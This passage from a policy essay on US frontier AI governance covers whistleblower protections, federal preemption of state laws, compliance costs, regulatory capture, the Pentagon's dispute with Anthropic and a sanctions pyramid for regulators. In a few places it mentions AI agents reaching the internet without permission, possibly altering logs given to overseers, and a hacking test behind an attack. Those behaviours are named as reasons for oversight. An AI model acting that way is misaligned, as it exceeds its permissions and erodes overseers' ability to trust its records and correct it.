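Other employees have mainly offered judgments. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic because the companies cared more about beating rivals than about safety. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen sent their separate requests to OpenAI that week, and lawmakers appeared to be responding partly to Coxon's warning, according to Boston 25 News. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) describes how senior Democrats called for new restrictions in November after Axios reported on safety alarms inside the companies.

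An insider's opinion deserves attention, but it can't establish what happened in a particular test. Employees may also have seen only part of the company's work or have a grievance against it. A committee can address both problems by checking their claims against internal records.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The company can't punish them for such a report or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

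Suppose an engineer who works on Northmoor's sales software notices agents reaching the internet without permission. SB 53 probably doesn't protect the engineer, whose job doesn't involve safety incidents. It would cover a colleague on the safety team, but only if the colleague had reason to fear a catastrophe or suspect a breach of the law, and one strange connection might not be enough. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but only if they reasonably suspect that their employer is breaking some law. None of these rules clearly protects an employee who tells a journalist.

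The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover all of a developer's current and former employees and contractors. They could report to Congress or a federal agency as well as to their managers. The bill would protect reports about a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger was not catastrophic. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it did not decide within 180 days, go to federal court. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Employees could not sign these rights away, and companies could not force them into private arbitration.

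The bill would protect Northmoor's engineer better, though a court might still ask whether the strange connection was a substantial danger. Congress could remove that doubt by protecting good-faith reports of any unauthorized access by an agent. The House version has supporters in both parties but has been in the Education and Workforce Committee since May 2025 without a vote, according to Broadband Breakfast.

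The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and EU whistleblower law has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Legal protection has limits even when it applies. An employee who wins a retaliation case may wait years for compensation and find other AI companies unwilling to hire them. Secrecy agreements can also discourage employees from making lawful reports, because few want to risk a lawsuit to find out which reports are legal. Developers could easily reduce that fear by listing in every contract the authorities that staff may contact without permission.

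### Why inquiries often lead nowhere

Congress often draws attention to a problem and then drops it. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safe, but Congress did little to follow up. In September 2026 ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to pass AI legislation quickly and warned against relying on "self-selected public reporting" by companies. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled the next day's votes and the House began its election recess a day early.

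A committee can make its inquiry harder to drop by demanding documents before the hearing and setting a date to publish its findings. Members who have already read the 27 June records could ask a witness why the test continued. If members don't have the records, the witness can truthfully describe the company's policies and promise to send details later.

Party control decides which inquiries go ahead. Johnson had no interest in the hearings Casar wanted, and Trump called fears about AI a "hoax." From January, Republicans may see similar hearings as attacks on the president, and Democrats may prefer to ask questions that embarrass him rather than ask how a developer monitors its agents. But AI safety divides the parties less than most subjects, as Hawley's investigation shows. A new House caucus on AI safety, chaired by two Democrats and one Republican, plans to examine incidents as they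 happen, according to Lau and colleagues. A caucus has no subpoena power, so it would need a committee's help if a company refused to cooperate.

Johnson has argued that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the industry to write rules for AI, according to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike*. He has a point about technical standards, but legislators don't need to understand how a model works to ask who received an alert and who had the authority to stop a test. They need experts to judge whether a company's repairs will work, or whether agents have altered the logs it hands over. The Office of Technology Assessment supplied such advice until Congress closed it in 1995, and GAO now does some of this work.

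A single committee on AI could hire its own specialists and retain them between inquiries. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out such a panel in the House, but that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their jurisdictions. If they succeed, several committees may each question OpenAI about the same attack without any of them employing enough engineers to check the answers.

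## Which government makes the rules

Congress is still debating a federal AI law, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. A federal law could leave those state laws in place, add to them or override them.

### Floors and ceilings

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can specify how much state law a statute overrides, and its choice matters most where a state's rules are stricter than the federal ones.

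Suppose Congress makes developers publish safety frameworks but doesn't require audits, while Illinois requires a yearly audit. If the federal law is a floor, it displaces only weaker state rules, so Northmoor must still hire an auditor. If it is a ceiling, it also displaces stricter state rules, so Northmoor can skip the audit.

Congress could also say nothing about state law. Courts would then generally strike down a state rule only if a company couldn't obey both laws, or if the state rule obstructed what Congress was trying to achieve. Northmoor can both publish a framework and hire an auditor, so Illinois would probably win. But Northmoor could argue that Congress had decided against audits, and the case might take years.

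### From the moratorium to the three-year freeze

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The margin overstates the opposition, because some supporters of the moratorium, including Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

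President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That would take a statute or a court ruling. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

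In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would freeze existing and new laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", including ordinary models as well as frontier ones. Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law on disclosing training data and "federalize" the three states' frontier laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

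States could still have regulated a model's release and what happened afterwards, so California might have defended the reports it requires on newly released models. But the draft counted testing before release as development, and would have voided a state law written specifically to control tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the freeze in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

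States could also have given up three years of lawmaking in exchange for about two years of assessments. The freeze would have begun when the bill became law, but large developers would have had up to a year to hire an IVO, and the IVO rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption made it harmful overall.

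### Section 9 and the November outlines

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, has a narrower clause. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

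Within the three areas, section 9 would stop states from requiring more than the federal bill does. Developers would still face the bill's yearly compliance audit, but Illinois could not require auditors to judge whether a developer's safeguards were strong enough. This limit would also cover confidential reports, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines transparency to include disclosures made "to any State."

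The word "new" might refer only to duties that states create after the federal law passes, in which case SB 53 would survive. But Rep. Trahan's office wrote in July that the clause was aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which suggests that the sponsors meant to displace existing duties too. States would lose the power to write these rules, though their attorneys general could still sue to enforce the federal rules if they opted in.

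On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would change section 9 to make the federal bill a minimum standard, so state laws that protect people more would remain in force. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

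Courts would still have to decide which laws are "more protective". California's deadline for incident reports is weaker than the federal bill's, but its ban on misleading statements is broader. A court that compared the laws rule by rule would replace California's deadline and keep its ban. A court that compared whole laws would have to keep both or discard both. Trahan should specify rule-by-rule comparison in the bill.

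Also on 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, says it leaves room for her state to set its own safeguards, so a floor has some Republican support.

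| Proposal in 2026 | State rules it would displace | A stricter state audit |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years | Void |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July | Developers' duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Void |
| Trahan's outline, November | Rules less protective than the federal ones | Survives |
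| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Weaker rules, since Jacobs describes a floor | Survives |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts | Probably void |

### Lawsuits and pressure on the states

The Trump administration has influenced state laws even without a preemption statute. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which covered automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans rather than frontier risks. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. According to EPIC, the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but they set no precedent on whether a state can regulate frontier developers.

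A developer challenging SB 53 could argue that the law interferes with interstate commerce. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A free speech claim might do better, because in 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. California could reply that safety test results are facts about a product, but a developer might argue that its judgments about catastrophic risk are opinions.

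In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission offered another theory when it sought comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Courts would not have to follow the statement in any case.

Political pressure worked faster in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

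### The case for one rulebook

A catastrophe caused by AI would not stop at a state border. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. State laws can also give one state too much influence. A developer that changes its safety process for California will usually use that process everywhere, but people in the other 49 states can't vote for California's legislators.

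Different state rules also take up experts' time. If ten states each required a separate audit costing $1 million, Northmoor could easily afford the $10 million total. But it would need ten teams of qualified auditors, and there may not be ten such teams for the whole industry. I think this is the best practical argument for national standards.

In November 2025 Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue, because he expects companies would adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

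Even if those assumptions are right, the estimate is of little use for judging frontier safety laws, because it covers state AI laws in general, and states enacted 131 of them in 2025 alone. SB 53 applies to a handful of developers and puts no duties on a hospital or shop that uses their models, so removing it would probably have little effect on adoption. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gives a better example of conflicting rules, though it has little to do with catastrophic risk. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict keeping the information needed to do so. He also worries about small businesses, which the frontier laws mostly exempt.

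### The case for stricter state laws

States have learned from one another quickly. Illinois took California's law and added yearly audits, and both Illinois and New York shortened the deadline for incident reports. The FRONTIER Act now includes both changes. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress would have had no state laws of this kind to learn from.

States may also correct mistakes sooner. The Hugging Face attack showed that California's definition of an incident was too narrow. California's legislators can widen it in their next session, but under a federal ceiling they would have to wait for Congress. Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", referring to a proposed three-year limit on state laws.

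A federal ceiling would be riskiest while federal oversight was still being built. Khan points out that the most important requirements in OpenAI's federal plan, including evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. If Congress cancelled state rules before those methods were ready, developers could face less oversight than they do now. At the very least, the ceiling should not take effect until the federal checks are working.

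The public seems to want more regulation, though surveys don't settle which government should provide it. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

States can also copy each other's mistakes, as New York did when it repeated California's narrow rule on reporting stolen model weights. Most states lack the staff to test frontier models. These are good reasons for a strong federal agency, but the agency would not need to bar states from setting stricter rules in order to do its work.

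Congress could also reduce duplication by making states accept a federal audit on any question the auditor had answered, while letting them ask further questions. SB 53 already lets California accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule. Illinois could then have an auditor test Northmoor's screening without paying a second team to read the same framework. I think a federal minimum standard with this rule would keep most of the benefits of a national standard and leave states free to improve on it.

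### How EU law reaches American developers

Congress can override an Illinois law but not an EU one. The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including by offering access over the internet, wherever the company is based. An American developer must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the model's technical documents and deals with the AI Office. The maximum fine is a percentage of worldwide turnover, which includes American sales.

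A company can avoid these duties by staying out of the European market. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a multimodal version of its Llama model from the EU because the rules were unpredictable. But most frontier developers want European customers, and running one safety process everywhere is usually easier than running two. Stronger tests or safeguards that the EU requires may therefore also protect Americans.

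European law can't replace an American one, though. Americans have no right to see the confidential reports that the AI Office receives, and the Act largely doesn't cover models that a company never puts on the market. If the Commission withdrew a dangerous model from Europe, its developer could keep selling it in the United States. A federal ceiling also wouldn't give companies the single set of rules they want, since Northmoor would still have to follow the EU's.

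### What the next Congress can pass

The FRONTIER Act was still in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

From January, Democrats will have enough House seats (259 or more) to pass a federal floor there. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster most bills that lack 60 votes, so the 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans even if all of them voted for the bill. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

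Trump would probably resist a federal minimum that states could exceed, since his administration has asked for a light national standard and opposed even a Republican bill in Utah. A Democratic House is unlikely to pass the federal limit on state rules that he wants. Fiefia, Schruers and Butler disagreed about preemption when they met in Washington on 1 December, but none of them predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. I think the chance of such a law by the end of 2027 is about one in five.

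Democrats also disagree about how far a federal law should go. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an outline that would let the government block unsafe models. It also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar responded by renewing his call for a ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Each version might attract some Democrats but lose others, and might also lose the Republicans needed to pass it.

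A narrow law on incident reporting has better prospects. The White House has already told companies to report incidents, so Trump could sign such a law without reversing his position. Congress could leave out a preemption clause and let the courts settle any conflicts, or attach the law to a defence or spending bill that Trump would find harder to veto. Industry groups would probably oppose a law that left stricter state rules in place, and their opposition could still lose it the four Republican votes.

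If Congress passes nothing, the states will keep passing their own laws. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. Each new state law would give developers another reason to want a federal one, and perhaps to accept audits or stricter incident reporting in return. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so developers may decide to wait for better terms.

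## How strict oversight can coexist with private development

Even people who want outside checks on frontier AI developers worry about the downsides of strict rules and about how a government might use the power to enforce them.

### Cost and delay

Published estimates of compliance costs mostly concern broader AI laws. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, used four language models to estimate that AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, could cost a firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls ordinary compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable" and tries language models as an alternative. The models' answers are still guesses, but even the $6 million estimate comes to only $600,000 a year, or about 0.02% of the yearly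 AI spending that would put a company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

Strict oversight of a frontier developer would cost much more than that. Suppose Northmoor pays $1 million a year for a compliance audit, $5 million for an IVO, $6 million for ten resident examiners and $30 million for 50 compliance staff of its own. The total is $42 million, or about 1.3% of the $3.3 billion a year that a company at the bottom of the top tier spends on AI.

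Delay could easily cost more. If holding back a model costs Northmoor 2% of its revenue, as assumed earlier, a single 30-day wait would cost it $107 million. The public would also wait longer for any benefits from the model.

Assessors can avoid much of this delay by starting before the model is ready. If they need 30 days and start 20 days early, the release slips by only ten days, at a cost of about $36 million. They would have to repeat some tests on the final version, but they would already know the company's systems. This gives resident examiners and embedded evaluators an advantage over auditors who arrive just before release.

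### Do rules for the largest firms still favor them?

A regulatory moat is a rule that protects established companies by making it harder for newcomers to compete. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned about such moats in a September 2026 paper, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Center also noted that the industry's own proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. So large developers could influence both which harms the law covers and who can afford to comply. *The Federal AI Moat*, an opinion piece in The Dossier, calls Anthropic's audit proposal a polite request for a "fence" around established companies.

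The size thresholds in the state laws partly answer this objection. Start-ups below the thresholds have fewer obligations than OpenAI, which should help them compete. New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

The compliance burden is heaviest for companies just above a threshold. A company that only just qualified as "large" under the FRONTIER Act would have averaged about $17 million in yearly revenue and $333 million in AI spending. A $1 million audit and ten compliance staff would together cost it $7 million, which is 42% of its revenue but only 2% of its AI spending. Investors who already pay for the computing power could probably pay for the audit too.

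Exempt companies can still lose business if customers prefer suppliers that have passed an audit. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, provides some evidence of this. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors shortly after the law took effect in 2018, and that the vendor market became 17% more concentrated. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors. The GDPR applied to companies of every size, so a law limited to frontier developers should have a weaker effect. But a hospital choosing an AI supplier might also avoid small ones.

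Secret rules can also favor large companies, because newcomers can't prepare for tests they haven't seen. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that a White House framework shared only with the largest developers could entrench their models.

I think strict oversight creates a real but fairly low barrier to new competitors, since anyone training a frontier model already needs a great deal of money for chips. King would put a company in the top tier if it passed either the revenue or the spending threshold. That would subject some newcomers to the full rules before they had any customers, but a company that can spend $10 billion on AI can afford an assessor. Congress could lower the barrier by charging fees in proportion to AI spending and publishing the rules that assessors apply.

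### Competition with China

The Associated Press reports that President Trump resists anything that could hinder the AI industry, which he sees as critical for global competition and as an engine of the stock market. A serious argument against long approval delays is that if American developers have to wait and Chinese developers don't, China could take the lead and gain military and economic advantages.

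Delay is a weaker argument against short checks, because accidents slow developers too. The Hugging Face attack, for example, contributed to OpenAI's training pauses in August. An inspector who had suspended one hacking test for a few days in June might have saved the company much of that time. Most inspections will find nothing serious, though, so an inspector who delays every routine step could slow developers more than accidents do.

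Some oversight helps protect the American lead, such as rules that make developers secure their models' weights. If Chinese spies copied a model's weights, they would get the results of months of training in one theft.

A long pause, however, could let China catch up. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The think tank recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on risk guidelines and on the technology for verifying agreements. Without reliable verification, each country would have to trust the others not to continue the research in secret.

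### Protecting trade secrets

A developer has good reason to hide its training methods and security measures from rivals. Redaction protects those secrets, but it also lets the developer hide embarrassing passages unless someone else can read the original.

Confidential filing gives the regulator the full text and the public a shorter version. California keeps incident reports confidential partly to protect trade secrets, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison.

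The Constitution also gives companies some protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's safety data could be its property, and that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data it had promised to keep secret. But the Court also held that the government could require such data as a condition of selling pesticides, and could disclose them if companies knew the terms in advance. Before developers file anything under an AI law, Congress should therefore specify in that law what officials may publish.

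Some material is too sensitive to send to an agency. Lawyers in patent cases often inspect source code on a computer with no internet connection, in a room that the other side controls, and can take away only limited printouts. Examiners could read an AI developer's security plans in a similar room and take away only their notes. The developer must not be able to censor those notes, because it could then use the arrangement to suppress criticism as well as to prevent theft.

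Evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as their test questions. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts, according to Google DeepMind staff. They expect this protection to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

### When companies or politicians capture the regulator

Developers can capture a public agency as well as an auditor that depends on their fees. Officials may rely on developers for information, hope to work for them later, or answer to politicians who want the industry's support. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) map the industry's interference in regulation and the government's complicity in it. Their remedies include binding rules for contacts between government and industry, independent audits and investigative journalism.

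Agencies could also make capture harder by using evaluators with different loyalties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests pairing an institution like RAND, which has experience with classified research, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. A developer would then have to win over both organizations.

Politicians can capture an agency too, by making its staff serve the president's interests instead of the law's purpose. Giving the agency's head a fixed term would help only a little, because Supreme Court decisions since 2020 have made it easier for presidents to dismiss such officials. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons for each decision and allowing quick challenges in court would be more dependable protections.

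### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what happened next in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

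On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. He said that if it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The threats contradicted each other, because the designation implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while using the Act implied that it was essential to national security.

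Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defense contractors could not do any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. In early March the department issued formal designations under two procurement laws. The department could instead have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, as the Yale Journal on Regulation points out.

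Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it due process. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. In the memo, the government relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into its models after the military installed them, which it later conceded was wrong. It also complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

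A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorized military tasks. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which concerned a different law, but said the law before them did not require a bad motive.

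The judges in Washington disagreed largely over the meaning of a few words in the law, which covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Her reading seems better to me because the words before "otherwise manipulate" describe hostile acts, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in the contract.

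The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their defense work, but doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

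The department had a legitimate interest, because an army can't depend on a tool whose maker might change how it behaves. But the department could have bought a different tool, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. Hegseth's broader ban would have punished the company far beyond the loss of the contract.

The dispute was about buying software, not regulating its safety, but it shows how an administration might misuse a power to halt models. A president who wanted a developer to drop its safety restrictions could threaten to suspend its products. An AI law could reduce that danger by requiring technical evidence before an order takes effect, forbidding officials to consider the company's public statements, and giving the safety regulator no role in purchasing decisions.

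### What the Constitution allows

The First Amendment protects companies from government punishment for their opinions. It also limits laws that make companies disclose opinions rather than facts, as the ruling on California's social media reports showed.

An appeals court reasoned similarly in August 2024 about a California law on children's online safety. The law required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children and to plan how to reduce those risks. State officials could demand the reports but had to keep them confidential. The court still found that California was probably violating the First Amendment by making companies give opinions about harmful content.

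A developer could cite that ruling to challenge SB 53's confidential summaries of catastrophic risk. California could answer that the summaries concern dangers such as weapons and escaped agents, not which content children should see. Legislators would reduce the legal risk by asking for test results, incident records and descriptions of safeguards before broad judgments about danger.

Judges have also limited laws that require labels on AI-generated content. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes. The judge might have allowed a smaller label, but the law required parody videos to carry one in text at least as large as any other text on the screen, which could have covered the whole picture.

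Due process usually entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something important. In an emergency, the government can act first but must then give the company a prompt hearing. Lin found that the Defense Department had not shown its case was that urgent. But the Washington court treated the department's procedural failures as harmless, on the grounds that a response from Anthropic would not have changed the decision. That reasoning weakens the right to respond, because an official who has already decided can always claim that no response would have mattered.

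Judicial review also depends on how much judges defer to the government. In April, the Washington court refused to pause the designation, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges did not want to manage military purchases during an active conflict. A developer that challenged an emergency order could face similar deference if officials cited national security, so Congress should tell courts to examine the technical evidence themselves.

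Courts also limit how agencies impose fines. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not seek penalties for fraud before an in-house judge, because the accused had a right to a jury trial. The ruling may not cover every AI safety violation, but an agency might have to go to court before fining a developer for misleading it, which would be fairer to the developer but considerably slower.

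### Public ownership

A government could own an AI developer or run its own project instead of overseeing private developers. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, falls between oversight and ownership, because the company stays private but the government can force it to accept government orders.

| | Private developers under strict oversight | Public ownership or a state-led project |
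|---|---|---|
| Control | Government sets limits but needs access and penalties to enforce them | Officials decide directly what to train, test and release |
| Speed | Competition encourages fast development; checks slow some steps | No need to release a model for revenue; military rivalry may still create a rush, and public hiring and purchasing can be slow |
| Concentration of power | A few companies hold the models; government, courts and rivals can restrain them | The same government may own the models, inspect them and use them |

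Public ownership would remove shareholders' pressure to release a model early. A single national project would also end the race between American companies, though not the one with China. But public ownership would be expensive, because the government would have to pay owners a fair price for their companies or build something comparable.

Government ownership doesn't guarantee that a facility runs safely. The US Department of Energy owned Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant near Denver that a contractor operated. In 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, and the contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Konisky and Teodoro (2016) found that government-owned facilities broke federal clean air and drinking water laws more often than private ones, and that regulators were less likely to penalize them. A government AI project would need an outside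 inspector at least as much as OpenAI does.

I think the strongest reason to keep frontier AI development in private hands, even though that leaves great power with a few executives, is the political danger of government control. Anthropic could refuse the Defense Department's demand and sue because it was a separate company with its own money and lawyers. The director of a government laboratory who refused such a demand could lose their job the same day.

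Governments can build public research capacity without taking over the developers. SB 53 includes plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the University of California might run. According to a California Legislature analysis, the cost to the university is unknown but potentially significant. Such a cluster could help independent researchers check developers' claims, but it would not give them access to unreleased models.

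### The pyramid of sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose that a regulator start with persuasion and move to harsher measures only if a company resists. They picture these measures as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base because the regulator uses it most often. Above it are warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the top, its permanent loss.

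Starting with persuasion saves a small agency's time and encourages companies to admit problems. But persuasion works only if companies believe the regulator will escalate if they refuse. If Northmoor knows that a refusal will bring only another letter, it can ignore the first one. When a company starts to cooperate, the regulator should move back down the pyramid, so that the company always has something to gain by fixing the problem.

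The powers over American frontier developers could fit this order if narrow restrictions, such as suspending a single test, ranked below criminal penalties, since such restrictions can cost a company very little.

| Step | Response to a developer | Legal basis at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions, advice and an agreed repair | Voluntary agreements |
| 2 | Formal finding with a deadline for repairs | No clear federal power; the FRONTIER Act would produce findings but may not make repairs compulsory |
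| 3 | Civil penalties | State laws; larger daily fines in the FRONTIER Act |
| 4 | Suspension of one test or capability | Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, for imminent catastrophic risk only |
| 5 | Criminal prosecution | FRONTIER Act, for wilfully breaching an emergency order |
| 6 | Suspension of a model, or loss of the right to operate | Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act; company charters in other proposals |

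Suppose an examiner finds on 1 March that Northmoor's screening for biological weapons is easy to get around. The examiner asks Northmoor to fix it within a week. If the fix works, the matter ends. If Northmoor refuses, the regulator issues a formal finding on 8 March and starts seeking daily fines on 15 March. On 22 March it orders Northmoor to switch off the model's answers on dangerous biology. If Northmoor defies that order, the regulator can suspend the whole model.

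Current American law is weakest in the middle steps between mild and drastic action. In June, the Commerce Department went from asking Anthropic for a fix to imposing controls that took two models offline for every customer. The Defense Department also moved from negotiation to a sweeping ban within days. An agency without middle steps will often do too little or too much. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes agreed standards, certified outside audits, and civil and criminal penalties for serious violations, which would fill some of this gap.

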